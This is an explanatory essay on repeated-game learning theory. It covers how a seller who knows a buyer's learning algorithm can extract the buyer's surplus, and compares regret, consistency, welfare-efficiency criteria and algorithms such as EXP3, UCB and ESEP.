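# Safety and welfare efficiency of a learning algorithm facing a best-responding opponent

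## A learner that commits and an opponent that best-responds

A learning algorithm for a repeated game is a rule for choosing a player's action in each round, based on what the player has seen in earlier rounds. Firms use such rules to bid in online advertising auctions, where the same bidder and platform meet repeatedly. Much of the theory is about how quickly a learner comes to do well in a fixed environment. The problem changes when the learner faces an opponent that has its own interests, knows the algorithm and plans its play accordingly.

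The learner, the player who relies on the algorithm, can then fail in two ways. The opponent may use its knowledge to take nearly everything the interaction produces. Or the learner may guard against this so strictly that the interaction produces nothing, in the extreme case by refusing every trade. *Robust Online Learning with Private Information* (Okumura, 2025) studies both failures in a model of a buyer who deals repeatedly with one seller. Its two versions use essentially the same trading model. The May 2025 version includes a criterion for welfare, the sum of both players' gains. The main text of the December 2026 version replaces that criterion with a stronger protection for the buyer.

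### Planning over the whole game

Two players play the same one-round game T times, and both know T. Each cares about its average payoff, without discounting later rounds. Most results concern large T, so a phase that takes up a vanishing share of the rounds has almost no effect on a player's average payoff, however badly it goes. Before the first round, the learner commits to an algorithm. The opponent sees the algorithm and then chooses a strategy for the entire game.

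An opponent facing a learning algorithm has no reason to maximise its payoff round by round, because its current actions influence what the learner does later. *Planning Against Learning in Rank-1 Games* (Overman, 2026) isolates this effect in a small game where each side has two actions. The opponent earns 1 when both players choose their second action, and nothing otherwise. The learner earns 1 when the opponent chooses its first action and the learner chooses its second, and nothing otherwise. The opponent's first action therefore never earns it anything, and an opponent that considered only the current round would never play it.

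The learner in this game follows replicator dynamics, a continuous-time rule that shifts weight towards actions that have paid well so far. Time that the opponent spends on its first action pulls the learner towards its second, which is where the opponent wants it. If the opponent trains the learner for a time τ and then switches to harvesting, it earns

(T − τ) · σ(ητ), with σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)),

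where η is the speed at which the learner adjusts and σ(ητ) is the weight that the learner has come to put on its second action. After the switch both of the learner's actions earn it nothing, so the weights stay where they are. For η = 4/T the best moment to switch comes after about a fifth of the game, and the opponent earns roughly 0.55T. No constant strategy earns it more than 0.5T.

A best response to an algorithm is thus a best course of play, which takes into account how each step will affect the learner. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, note that such a course may not exist, because if the learner's rule jumps at some point, the opponent can get ever closer to the highest payoff without reaching it. The December 2026 version of Okumura's paper deals with this by using asymptotically optimal responses, which are strategies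 whose average payoff approaches the best attainable against the algorithm as the game grows long.

Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that, in general games against a broad class of standard learners, no efficient procedure can guarantee that the opponent's average payoff per round is within a certain fixed amount of the optimum, unless P = NP. Assuming that the opponent best-responds therefore means assuming that it has considerable competence as well as knowledge.

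### Who knows what

In the trading model, the buyer knows how much it values the good, while the seller has only a prior, a probability for each possible valuation. The buyer has to protect its valuation, but an algorithm can reveal it, since buyers with different valuations will behave differently under the same algorithm.

The buyer does not know the seller's prior, or whether the seller adapts at all. Okumura's leading case is an advertiser in an online auction. If rival bids follow a stable distribution and the platform leaves its reserve prices (the minimum prices it accepts) unchanged, the advertiser faces something like a fixed environment. If the advertiser is effectively the only bidder for some group of users and the platform keeps adjusting the reserve price, it faces a strategic seller. The advertiser can find it hard to tell which situation it is in, because the platform's rules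 are often opaque. Okumura assumes that the buyer has no prior over these possibilities and therefore no expected payoff to maximise, and observes that the literature has no standard account of what a rational learner would do here. Researchers instead use a set of criteria, and an algorithm may meet some but not others.

In other models, the learner also does not know the opponent's payoff function. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) compares the algorithms such a learner could choose across all the payoff functions the opponent might have. The buyer in the trading model has an advantage over this learner because it knows that the seller wants revenue and will not sacrifice revenue merely to hurt the buyer.

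The strategic player may also be the one who is uninformed about payoffs. In *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025), a principal who anticipates the agent's learning algorithm can find out about the agent only by observing its decisions. A seller trying to discover a buyer's valuation is in a similar position.

The learner does not know which kind of opponent it will meet, so it makes sense to look for one algorithm with guarantees against both. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) gives such an algorithm for players with spending limits. It caps what any adaptive opponent can earn at a fixed benchmark per round, plus a total error of order √T. It also keeps regret low on every stretch of rounds in which the opponent's play comes from one distribution.

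### The trading model

Before play starts, the buyer's valuation θ is drawn at random from a finite set that both sides know, and it stays fixed for all T rounds. A seller who discovers θ can therefore use it in every remaining round. In much of the earlier work on selling to learning buyers, the valuation changes from round to round, so a seller who discovers the current valuation learns little about later ones.

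In each round the buyer chooses an action a from a finite set A; in an auction, the actions are bids. At the same moment the seller chooses a mechanism, which specifies two things for every action the buyer might take: an allocation x(a), equal to 1 if the buyer receives the good and 0 if not, and a payment p(a) between zero and some upper bound. The May 2025 version sets the bound at 1/2 and keeps valuations below that, purely as a normalisation. One action, a₀, is an opt-out. It always gives x(a₀) = 0 and p(a₀) = 0, so the buyer can walk away from any round at no cost. The payoffs for the round are

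buyer: u(a, (x, p), θ) = θx(a) − p(a)

seller: v(a, (x, p)) = p(a).

A posted price is the simplest mechanism of this kind. One action buys the good at the stated price, and every other action brings nothing and costs nothing. The seller can also attach different prices to different actions, change them every round, and charge for an action without delivering anything.

After each round, the buyer learns the allocation and payment for the action it took, but not what other actions would have brought. This is called bandit feedback. The seller knows its own mechanism and sees the buyer's action, but never sees θ. An algorithm takes θ and T as inputs and returns a complete strategy for the buyer. A seller who knows the algorithm therefore knows how a buyer of each valuation would behave, and can compare that with the behaviour it observes.

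Adding the two payoffs makes the payment drop out:

[θx(a) − p(a)] + p(a) = θx(a).

Average welfare over the game is θ times the share of rounds in which the buyer gets the good. The price affects only how the gains are split. Welfare can therefore be at its maximum while the buyer gets almost nothing, as happens when the good changes hands in every round at a price just under θ. This outcome is known as full-surplus extraction. An algorithm that always opts out never loses money and even counts as partially safe, meaning that no seller can take nearly the full surplus from every type, but it produces zero welfare. Okumura's May 2025 version rules out such algorithms with a separate requirement, welfare efficiency, under which welfare must approach θ for every valuation when the adaptive seller best-responds.

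### Two kinds of seller, and what a buyer can ask for

A stationary seller draws its mechanism in every round from the same distribution μ, whatever the buyer does. An adaptive seller knows the algorithm, holds a prior π that gives every valuation some probability, and chooses a strategy for the whole game to maximise its expected average revenue,

Σ_θ π(θ) · E[(1/T) Σₜ pₜ(aₜ) | θ].

The most common yardstick for a learner is external regret. It compares what the buyer earned with what the best single action would have earned against the same sequence of mechanisms:

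maxₐ Σₜ u(a, (xₜ, pₜ), θ) − E[Σₜ u(aₜ, (xₜ, pₜ), θ)].

An algorithm has no external regret if this difference stays below some bound R(T) for every valuation and every sequence of mechanisms, and R(T)/T goes to zero as T grows. In the long run, the buyer then does as well on average as the best fixed action would have done.

The comparison holds the seller's sequence fixed, which is odd when the seller reacts to the buyer. Suppose a seller raises its price after seeing the buyer accept a lower one. The regret calculation applies the higher price to every alternative, including refusing at the start, although a refusal might have led the seller to cut its price. Okumura credits Arora and colleagues with a sounder notion, policy regret, which lets the opponent's play change with the learner's. They also showed that policy regret cannot be meaningfully bounded without restricting what the opponent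 may do. Okumura restricts the opponent by assuming that the adaptive seller maximises revenue.

Consistency asks for less than no external regret. The algorithm must do as well in the long run as the best fixed action, but only against stationary sellers:

T · maxₐ E_μ[u(a, (x, p), θ)] − E[Σₜ u(aₜ, (xₜ, pₜ), θ)] ≤ R(T) for every θ and every μ,

again with R(T)/T going to zero. (The May 2025 version calls this "no weak external regret".) Any algorithm with no external regret is consistent, since a stationary seller simply generates sequences at random and the stronger guarantee covers each of them. Faced with a constant price, a consistent buyer ends up buying in nearly every round if the price is below its valuation, and in almost none if the price is above it. At a price exactly equal to the valuation, anything goes.

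A more modest aim is the security value, the most that a player can guarantee itself in one round whatever the other side does:

max over mixed actions α of min over (x, p) of E[θx(a) − p(a)], with a drawn from α.

In the trading model, the buyer's security value is zero. The buyer can guarantee zero by opting out, but no more, because the seller can always decline to deliver. A buyer's algorithm is individually rational if its long-run average payoff is at least zero against any seller strategy. Any algorithm with no external regret meets this condition, because opting out earns exactly zero against every sequence of seller actions and the algorithm must do at least as well on average in the long run. The no-regret guarantee alone does not ensure more than this, since Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that in general games all no-regret algorithms give the learner the same worst-case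 payoff, the security value.

Consistency alone does not guarantee the learner even a payoff of zero. Uniform Exploration, a standard consistent algorithm, tries each action for a set number of rounds and then repeats the one with the best average for the rest of the game. If a buyer uses it, the seller can give the good away during the trial rounds, which make up a vanishing share of the total, and then charge more than the buyer's valuation. The buyer keeps buying and loses money in almost every round.

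### Three valuations and one price

Suppose the buyer's valuation is 1, 2 or 3, each with probability 1/3, and payments can go up to some bound above 3. This setup differs from Okumura's only in scale. If the buyer gets the good in every round, welfare averages (1 + 2 + 3)/3 = 2 per round, the most any algorithm can achieve.

If the seller plays once and posts a price p, a buyer accepts when its valuation θ is at least p. The seller's expected revenue is therefore p times the probability that θ ≥ p.

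| Price | Valuations that buy | Revenue | Buyer's expected gain | Welfare | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2, 3 | 4/3 | 1/3 | 5/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The seller posts 2. A buyer with valuation 1 doesn't buy, although the good costs the seller nothing, so expected welfare is 1/3 below its maximum, a loss of one sixth. A buyer with valuation 3 gets a surplus of 1, and the others get none. Welfare is also lost with other valuations. In *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2013) give an example with five equally likely valuations from 1 to 5, where the monopolist charges 3 and a fifth of the possible welfare is lost.

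The seller accepts the welfare loss because it maximizes revenue, not welfare. Cutting the price from 2 to 1 would add 1 × 1/3 = 1/3 in expected revenue from the buyer with valuation 1, but lose 1 × 2/3 = 2/3 from buyers with valuations 2 and 3, who would have bought at the higher price. A seller with a competitor might have to cut the price anyway, but a monopolist does not. Buyers as a group would gain more from the cut than the seller would lose, but the seller cannot collect the difference because buyers with high valuations would pretend to have low ones.

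The seller could try to recover the lost trade by adding a lottery ticket aimed at the buyer with valuation 1, offering a one-half chance of the good for a payment of 1/2. But a buyer with valuation 2 could also take the ticket and gain 2 × 1/2 − 1/2 = 1/2, so the seller can charge that buyer no more than 3/2 for certain delivery. A buyer with valuation 3 will then pay 3/2 too. Revenue is (1/2 + 3/2 + 3/2)/3 = 7/6, halfway between what the prices 1 and 2 earn. More generally, Okumura's December 2026 version, building on work by Skreta, shows that once the seller has charged as much as the buyers' incentives permit, any one-shot scheme earns a weighted average of posted-price revenues, so no such scheme can earn more than the best single price.

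In the repeated game, a seller can still secure close to the one-shot revenue of 4/3 per round against any consistent buyer by posting a price of 2 − δ every round, where δ is a small discount. The discount breaks the tie between buying and not buying for a buyer with valuation 2. That buyer forgoes at least δ in each round it doesn't buy, so if its average regret is at most e, it misses at most a share e/δ of the rounds. The seller knows the algorithm and therefore e, so it can set δ near the square root of e. Both the discount and the share of missed sales then shrink to zero as T grows. A buyer with valuation 1 learns not to buy.

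Whether the seller can get more than 4/3 depends on what it learns about the buyer. If it knew the buyer's valuation, it could charge exactly that price, whether 1, 2 or 3. Trade would always take place, and the seller would collect all 2 units of welfare. Bergemann and colleagues prove that, depending on the seller's information, any split is possible in which the buyer gets at least zero, the seller gets at least its one-price revenue, and the two together get no more than the maximum welfare. Kuwahara (2026), in *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'*, found a mistake in one of their supporting propositions, but the main result stands.

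In the running example, the buyer could in principle keep as much as 2 − 4/3 = 2/3 with no trade lost. One way to achieve this is to sort buyers into two groups. The first contains everyone with valuation 1, half of those with valuation 2 and half of those with valuation 3, and the second contains the rest. In the first group, prices 1 and 2 earn the same revenue, so the seller is willing to charge 1. In the second, it charges 2. Everyone buys and the seller still earns 4/3. In a one-shot market an outside party would have to supply the sorting, but in the repeated game the seller's information comes from the buyer's own choices, and so from the algorithm the buyer has committed to.

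## The case for low regret: trade goes through but the opponent takes the gains

No external regret is an attractive guarantee for a buyer because, unlike most, it requires no assumptions about the seller. The buyer need not know the seller's prior or whether the seller adapts. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) describes no regret as a lower bound on rationality. A player who best-responds has no regret, but simple procedures can also achieve it without computing a best response.

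One such procedure is EXP3, which needs only bandit feedback. It gives every action a weight and picks actions at random in proportion to their weights. After each round it sees the payoff of the chosen action only, so it scales that observation up according to how unlikely the choice was, which keeps its estimates right on average. Actions with better estimates gain weight. The December 2026 version of Okumura's paper gives a bound on its regret per round,

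(θ + p_max) · √(2K ln K / T),

where K is the number of actions and p_max the highest possible payment. For a buyer with valuation 3, two actions, a payment cap of 4 and a million rounds, the bound is about 0.012 per round, whatever the seller does. The buyer gets consistency as part of the bargain and, because it can opt out, a long-run average payoff of at least zero.

Low regret also makes it possible to infer a learner's valuation from its behaviour. Hartline describes a method by Nekipelov and colleagues that recovers bidders' private valuations from auction data by assuming that the bidders have low regret. Each alternative bid gives an inequality relating the bidder's valuation to its regret, and together these inequalities narrow down the valuations that fit the data. A seller can make the same kind of inference during the game, and can choose prices that make the inference easy.

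### How the seller finds the valuation

Okumura's extraction theorem applies to every algorithm with no external regret. For any small ε and any sufficiently long game, the seller has a single strategy that collects an average of at least θ − ε per round, whatever the buyer's valuation θ. The same strategy works for every prior.

In the running example, the buyer's valuation is 1, 2 or 3, and we again assume that payments cannot exceed 4. The seller first tests prices midway between neighbouring valuations, posting 2.5 for a set number of rounds and then 1.5 for another set number. For the rest of the game, it posts a price just below the valuation it infers from the buyer's purchases.

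| Valuation | In most rounds at 2.5 | In most rounds at 1.5 | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | buys | buys | just under 3 |
| 2 | refuses | buys | just under 2 |
| 1 | refuses | refuses | just under 1 |

The regret guarantee limits how often the buyer can depart from this pattern. Let R be the bound on the buyer's total regret over the game. At a price of 2.5, a buyer with valuation 3 forgoes 0.5 each time it refuses, and a buyer with valuation 2 loses 0.5 each time it buys, so either buyer makes at most 2R wrong choices on average. If the seller keeps the price at 2.5 for 80R rounds, at most 2.5% of the choices are wrong on average. By Markov's inequality, the probability that half or more are wrong is at most 5%.

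This reasoning has a gap. The guarantee covers only the game as a whole, so a buyer could accumulate regret during a test and make up for it later. To close the gap, Okumura considers an imaginary seller who runs the same test and then stops trading until the end of the game. Against that seller, nothing after the test can change the buyer's regret, so the bound must already hold when the test ends. The buyer cannot tell the two sellers apart until the test ends, so it behaves the same way against both up to that point.

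Posting prices in descending order helps the seller identify buyers who should refuse. Such a buyer has seen only prices above its valuation, so it has no earlier gains to offset its losses from buying. Buyers who should accept are harder to identify. A buyer with valuation 2 refuses at 2.5 and so ends that test much better off than if it had always bought. It can then refuse many good offers at 1.5 before always buying would have earned it more. The seller therefore has to make the test at 1.5 much longer. In Okumura's construction, it lasts 25,680R rounds if the seller accepts a 5% chance of error in each test.

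Both tests last a fixed multiple of R, so their share of the game shrinks to zero as R/T does. But the multiples are huge. With the EXP3 bound above, R is about 11.7√T, and the game must last more than about nine trillion rounds for the tests to fill less than a tenth of it. Okumura chose these lengths to work against every no-regret algorithm, and a seller who knows it faces EXP3 can identify the buyer much sooner. The theorem describes a limit and does not establish how much a buyer would lose in a game of realistic length.

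After the tests, a buyer whose valuation the seller has estimated correctly gains a small amount Δ from each purchase. It can miss some of these purchases, but only as many as its regret bound and its advantage from the test rounds allow. Okumura's bound on what the seller collects puts the losses together:

average payment ≥ (θ − Δ) · [1 − S/T − (n − 1)δ − (R + p_max·S)/(ΔT)].

Here S is the number of test rounds, n the number of possible valuations and δ the tolerated error in each test. The terms subtracted inside the bracket account for the test rounds, the risk of a wrong estimate and the missed purchases. The seller can make Δ and δ as small as it likes, and the remaining terms vanish as T grows.

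Okumura extends the result to a buyer who has to learn its own valuation. In this setting, the good's value varies randomly from round to round around a fixed mean that neither side knows at first, and the seller extracts that mean.

### Why trade still takes place

In the running example, the seller earns 2 per round in the limit, the maximum welfare, and the buyer earns nothing. The best single price would leave the buyer an average of 1/3 per round but lose a sixth of the welfare. Compared with that price, an adaptive seller makes the buyer worse off but the outcome more efficient.

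Okumura shows that this happens under every asymptotically optimal response. A no-regret buyer's average payoff cannot be negative in the long run, so its average payment cannot exceed its valuation θ. The extraction strategy brings the average payment arbitrarily close to θ for every valuation at once. The seller's prior gives each valuation some probability, so a seller who collected noticeably less from any one of them would fall short of the best attainable revenue. Every type therefore pays θ on average in the limit. A buyer can pay that much without a negative payoff only if it receives the good in almost every round.

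An algorithm with no external regret is therefore welfare efficient in the sense of the May 2025 version. The algorithm guarantees the buyer a payoff of only zero, and a best-responding seller holds the buyer to exactly that. The seller has no reason to forgo trades, because it collects the value of each one.

### Earlier ways of exploiting a learner

The idea that a seller could take all the gains from trade with a no-regret buyer goes back to *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017). The buyer in that paper draws a new valuation every round, so the seller can't learn a fixed valuation and instead exploits the buyer's reliance on past payoffs. Many standard algorithms, including EXP3, are mean-based, meaning they almost never choose an action whose total payoff so far is clearly below that of another.

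Braverman and colleagues give an example in which the buyer's valuation is 1/4 with probability 1/2, and 1/2 or 1 with probability 1/4 each. The best fixed price earns the seller 1/4 per round. Suppose the seller instead gives the good away for the first half of the game and charges 1 in the second half. In rounds when its valuation is 1/2, the buyer has gained enough from buying in the first half that it keeps paying 1 until the end. In rounds when its valuation is 1/4, it keeps buying until two thirds of the way through the game. The seller averages 1/3 per round. By offering more bids, each with its own timed switch from free to expensive, the seller can get arbitrarily close to the full welfare of 1/2.

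The scheme works only if the buyer is willing to bid above its valuation. If the buyer never overbids, and the auction gives it no reason to, the seller can still beat the best fixed price but cannot generally take everything. In the same example, Braverman and colleagues describe such an auction that earns 7/24 per round. When the buyer's valuation is fixed, refusing to overbid doesn't give it even this partial protection, because Okumura's seller ends up charging a correctly identified buyer slightly less than its valuation.

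Braverman and colleagues also found a no-regret algorithm that limits their seller to the revenue of the best fixed price. With this algorithm, the buyer also has no regret relative to playing as it would have with a lower valuation. In the example, the buyer with valuation 1/2 would then have copied the buyer with valuation 1/4 and stopped in time. This remedy relies on the seller not knowing the buyer's valuation in a given round. If the valuation is fixed, a seller who has identified it can set the price accordingly, and a buyer with valuation 3 never sees the offers that a buyer with valuation 1 would have received.

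Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, moved the question from auctions to general two-player games in which the opponent knows the learner's payoffs. Their benchmark is the opponent's Stackelberg value, which is what it earns by committing to its best fixed strategy, possibly a random mix of actions, when the learner best-responds. Under mild conditions, an opponent can get arbitrarily close to this value against any no-regret learner by playing that strategy throughout. Against a mean-based learner it can sometimes do better, as in the following game. Each cell gives the opponent's payoff and then the learner's, and ε is a small positive number.

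| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, ε | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent's Stackelberg value is zero. If it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner answers with Middle and the opponent gets −2. If it plays Bottom less often, no column gives it more than zero. The opponent can do better by playing Top for the first half of the game and Bottom for the second. The learner first settles on Left. When Left starts producing losses in the second half, the learner soon moves to Right. Middle would give the learner 1 per round, but it did so badly in the first half that its record does not recover until the game is nearly over. The opponent gets 2 per round while the learner plays Right, which averages to about 1 per round over the whole game.

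In both these papers the opponent knows the payoffs, or at least their distribution. Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023), in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, study an opponent who has to discover the learner's payoffs during play, as Okumura's seller does. The opponent holds one strategy fixed until it dominates the learner's history and the learner best-responds to it. The opponent learns one thing about the learner's preferences from each such episode, and after enough episodes it knows its approximate Stackelberg strategy. Okumura notes that this method also extracts the full surplus in the trading model.

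The method of Brown and colleagues requires an "anytime" guarantee, under which regret over the first t rounds is at most of order tᶜ, with c below 1, for every t up to T. Okumura requires only that average regret vanish by the end of the game. A buyer that acted at random for the first √T rounds and then switched to EXP3 would violate the anytime condition, since its early regret could grow in proportion to t. Its average regret over the full game would still vanish, so Okumura's theorem applies to it. Okumura can drop the anytime condition because, in trade, the seller can stop offering the good and the buyer can opt out. Other games may not have equivalent options.

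### Stronger forms of regret

A defender of low regret could reply that external regret is too weak. In the game above, the learner played Right almost only in rounds when Middle would have given it a payoff 1 higher. External regret misses this because it compares the learner's play only with playing a single action in every round. Requiring no swap regret rules this out, because the learner then could not have gained by replacing Right with Middle wherever it played Right.

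Deng and colleagues prove that, in the long run, no opponent can earn more than its Stackelberg value against a learner with no swap regret. The proof groups the rounds by the learner's action. In each group, that action must be close to a best response to the opponent's average play. The opponent could have committed to that average, so its payoff in the group is at most about its Stackelberg value. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) show in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* that the condition is also necessary, because for any algorithm without low swap regret there is a game where an opponent earns substantially more than its Stackelberg value.

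Researchers call an algorithm strategically robust if it imposes this cap on the opponent. How much the cap protects the learner depends on the Stackelberg value. When the valuation is private and changes every round, the seller's Stackelberg value is the revenue from the best single price, which is 4/3 in the running example. Okumura points out that when the valuation is fixed, the Stackelberg value must be calculated separately for each type. A seller committing to a price against a buyer with valuation 3 would choose a price just under 3. The caps are therefore 1, 2 and 3, so a seller can take the entire surplus without exceeding them.

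The buyer in the running example has only two actions, buying and not buying. Deng and colleagues prove that with two actions, any algorithm with no external regret also has no swap regret. The buyer therefore already has the stronger guarantee of no swap regret, but the seller still takes all the gains from trade.

Another reply is that regret should take the opponent's reactions into account. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) argues that external regret has no natural interpretation against an adaptive opponent. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) defines policy regret by comparing the learner's payoff with what it would have earned by playing the same action in every round, with the opponent reacting to that history.

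Average policy regret cannot vanish against every adaptive opponent. Suppose the buyer can bid in two ways, b and c. One seller gives the good away forever at b if the buyer's first action is b, and otherwise never trades. Another seller does the same with c. The buyer has to guess in the first round which seller it faces. Against at least one of them, it guesses wrong with probability at least one half, and that seller then never trades.

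Policy regret can vanish if the opponent's memory is bounded. Arora and colleagues give a general conversion for this case. It groups rounds into batches longer than the opponent's memory, so that the opponent's reactions to earlier batches fade. But the extracting seller remembers the tests for the rest of the game, so the conversion gives no guarantee against it.

Even low policy regret would not have protected the buyer in the running example. Suppose its valuation is 3. If it bought in every round, the seller would identify it and charge just under 3, leaving it almost no gain. It would also earn nothing by always refusing. Its policy regret is therefore close to zero, although it has lost its entire surplus. It would have done better to refuse throughout the tests, so that the seller took it for a buyer with valuation 1, and then buy at a price just under 1, earning about 2 per round.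 Policy regret misses this plan because it compares the buyer only with fixed actions. Arora and colleagues also treat a version that compares the learner with plans that switch actions, but their positive result for it again requires an opponent with bounded memory.

### Three algorithms built for fixed environments

Consistency is weaker than no external regret, so the extraction theorem does not rule out a consistent algorithm that protects the buyer. In the December 2026 version, Okumura constructs two that do, by having the buyer opt out for good if the seller's terms change too much. But three textbook algorithms that are consistent and do not guarantee low external regret fail to protect the buyer.

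UCB, short for upper confidence bound, chooses the action with the highest sum of two numbers: its average payoff so far and a bonus that shrinks as the algorithm tries the action more often. Suppose that the seller gives the good away at one action for the first √T rounds and offers nothing at the others. UCB keeps going back to the opt-out until its bonus has fallen to about θ, the value of the free good. This takes about

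2B² ln T / θ²

rounds, where B is the payment cap plus the highest valuation. A buyer that values the good more thus opts out less often, and the counts for valuations 1, 2 and 3 stand in the ratio 36 : 9 : 4. The seller reads off the valuation and charges just below it from then on. Okumura shows that no seller can push UCB's long-run payoff below zero, so the outcome is the same as with no external regret. The good changes hands in almost every round and the seller keeps the gains.

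Uniform Exploration and Successive Elimination do worse because they commit to an action and stop trying alternatives. Uniform Exploration commits at the end of its trial rounds. Successive Elimination keeps a range of plausible average payoffs for each action and permanently drops any action whose range lies entirely below another's. If the seller gives the good away at one action, the algorithm needs only on the order of ln T rounds to drop everything else, including the opt-out. Against either algorithm, the seller can then raise the price to the cap of 4 and keep it there without finding out the buyer's valuation. A buyer with valuation 1 loses 3 per round.

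These buyers also cannot be sure of receiving the good. Neither algorithm reacts once it has committed, so the seller would collect the same 4 per round if it stopped delivering. Welfare could then be anywhere between zero and its maximum, depending on what the seller does when delivery does not affect its revenue. A buyer with no external regret would opt out if the seller stopped delivering, so the seller would have to deliver to get paid.

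## The case for welfare: requiring that the gains from trade be realised

In the May 2025 version, Okumura makes delivery of the good a requirement in its own right. An algorithm is welfare efficient if, for any tolerance δ > 0, there is a number of rounds T̄ such that every game of at least T̄ rounds satisfies

E[(1/T) Σₜ θxₜ(aₜ) | θ] ≥ θ − δ for every valuation θ and every seller prior π

when the adaptive seller best-responds. The left-hand side is average welfare.

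Dividing this requirement by θ shows that the buyer must receive the good in at least a share 1 − δ/θ of the rounds. For δ = 0.03, that means 97% of rounds for a buyer with valuation 1 and 99% for a buyer with valuation 3. The algorithm must meet this threshold for each valuation separately. If only the average across valuations mattered, it could pass even if buyers with some rare valuation never traded.

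The condition applies only to the adaptive seller. A stationary seller that never delivers produces no welfare regardless of what the buyer does, so no algorithm could meet the condition against every stationary seller.

Always opting out fails this test. So does any algorithm that reproduces the one-shot outcome in the running example, because a buyer with valuation 1 then does not buy.

### Any division of the gains will do

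Welfare efficiency does not limit what either side gets. For example, suppose the buyer buys in every round, but opts out permanently the first time it fails to receive the good at a price of at most q. Payments can again go up to 4, and q can be any number above 0 and at most 4.

The seller's best response is to deliver at a price of q in every round but the last, when it has no future sales to protect and charges 4. Charging 4 earlier would bring in the same 4 once but forfeit q in each remaining round. The buyer therefore receives the good in at least T − 1 rounds, and welfare is at least θ(T − 1)/T. For the three valuations in the example, T̄ = 3/δ is long enough whatever the seller's prior, so the algorithm is welfare efficient for every q.

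| q | Seller's average revenue | Payoff, valuation 1 | Payoff, valuation 2 | Payoff, valuation 3 | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 2 |

With q = 4, every buyer loses money in every round and the algorithm still passes. A buyer who cares about its own payoff therefore needs an additional guarantee.

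The buyer gets nearly everything with q = 0.1, but it has reason to consider other algorithms because this one is not consistent. If a stationary seller always charges 1.5, a buyer with valuation 3 leaves after one round and forgoes a gain of 1.5 in every later round. Holding out for a low price works only against a seller that adapts, and the buyer does not know whether it faces one.

### When the seller earns the same without delivering

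Okumura also claims in the May 2025 version that every algorithm that fails partial safety is welfare efficient. The argument is that a seller can take nearly the full surplus from every type only if trade produces that surplus, which requires trade in nearly every round.

The claim holds for a learner that never accepts a loss on average, for the same reason that trade occurs with a no-regret buyer. If the algorithm fails partial safety, a best-responding seller's expected revenue comes within a small amount e of the average valuation. No type pays more than its valuation, so revenue from a type with valuation θ and prior probability π(θ) falls short of θ by at most e/π(θ), and welfare for that type is at least θ − e/π(θ). In the running example, where each valuation has probability 1/3, e = 0.01 means that welfare is within 0.03 of its maximum for every type.

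This bound depends on the prior. If valuation 1 had probability 1/1000, the same shortfall of 0.01 would give a bound of 10, which excludes nothing. For any given prior, a long enough game makes e small enough. But the May 2025 definition fixes T̄ first and then considers every prior, and a single T̄ may not work for priors that give some valuation less and less probability. The argument therefore establishes welfare efficiency only for a fixed prior as the game grows longer. The same qualification applies to algorithms with no external regret.

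The claim can fail without the assumption about losses. If a buyer buys in every round, whatever happens, the seller charges 4 every time and collects more than the full surplus from each type, so the algorithm is not partially safe. The seller collects the same 4 if it never delivers, because the trading model allows it to charge for an action that brings the buyer nothing. Never delivering is therefore also a best response, and it produces zero welfare. The claim then holds only if we assume that an indifferent seller delivers.

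Consistency does not solve the problem, because a buyer using Uniform Exploration or Successive Elimination is in the same position once it commits to an action.

The assumption that an indifferent seller delivers is fragile, because even a tiny production cost would end the indifference. Bergemann and colleagues, who study a seller that can divide its market into segments, set the cost of the good to zero. *The Limits of Price Discrimination with a Bayesian Seller* (2026) treats this as a harmless simplification when the cost is fixed and public. It is harmless there because the seller must deliver the good to earn anything, so one can subtract the cost from every valuation without changing the analysis. But if a seller can charge without delivering, and the buyer pays regardless, any positive cost makes non-delivery strictly better for the seller.

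One solution would be to change the model so that the seller can charge only for what it delivers, as under an ordinary posted price. The other is to choose an algorithm that makes the seller's future revenue depend on delivery. The buyer that leaves when it does not receive the good at a price of q or less does this, but gives up consistency.

### Explore-Signal-Exploit-Punish

Okumura's Explore-Signal-Exploit-Punish algorithm, or ESEP, combines the threat to leave with consistency. It is a variant of another algorithm in the May 2025 version, Explore-Exploit-Punish, under which a buyer that finds no acceptable terms stops trading. ESEP gives such a buyer a way to keep trading.

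The buyer first explores, taking each action a set number of times on a schedule that does not depend on its valuation, and records the average delivery and payment for each. Because every type of buyer behaves the same way, the seller learns nothing about the buyer and must choose its terms using only its prior.

The buyer then signals its valuation through a short sequence of actions. With K actions, L rounds allow Kᴸ sequences, so two actions and two rounds are enough for three types. One possible code for the running example follows.

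| Valuation | First signalling round | Second signalling round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | opt out | opt out |
| 2 | opt out | buy |
| 3 | buy | opt out |

(The three-type example in the May 2025 version uses one code word twice, so the seller could not tell two of the types apart.) The signal takes two rounds however long the game lasts. With this code it involves at most one purchase, so it costs the buyer no more than 4 in total.

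In the exploitation phase, a buyer that found acceptable terms while exploring repeats its best action. If the seller posted a price just under 2, buyers with valuations 2 and 3 keep buying at that price. A buyer with valuation 1 found the good too expensive and would do best to opt out if the price stayed the same. Under ESEP, it instead takes the buying action and accepts delivery at a small price ε, below the lowest positive valuation.

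If the seller departs from these terms by more than chance could explain, the buyer punishes the seller by opting out for the rest of the game.

The signal is necessary because all three types now take the same action. Without it, the seller would not know whether to charge nearly 2 or only ε. One bit is enough, since the seller needs to know only whether the buyer accepted the explored terms.

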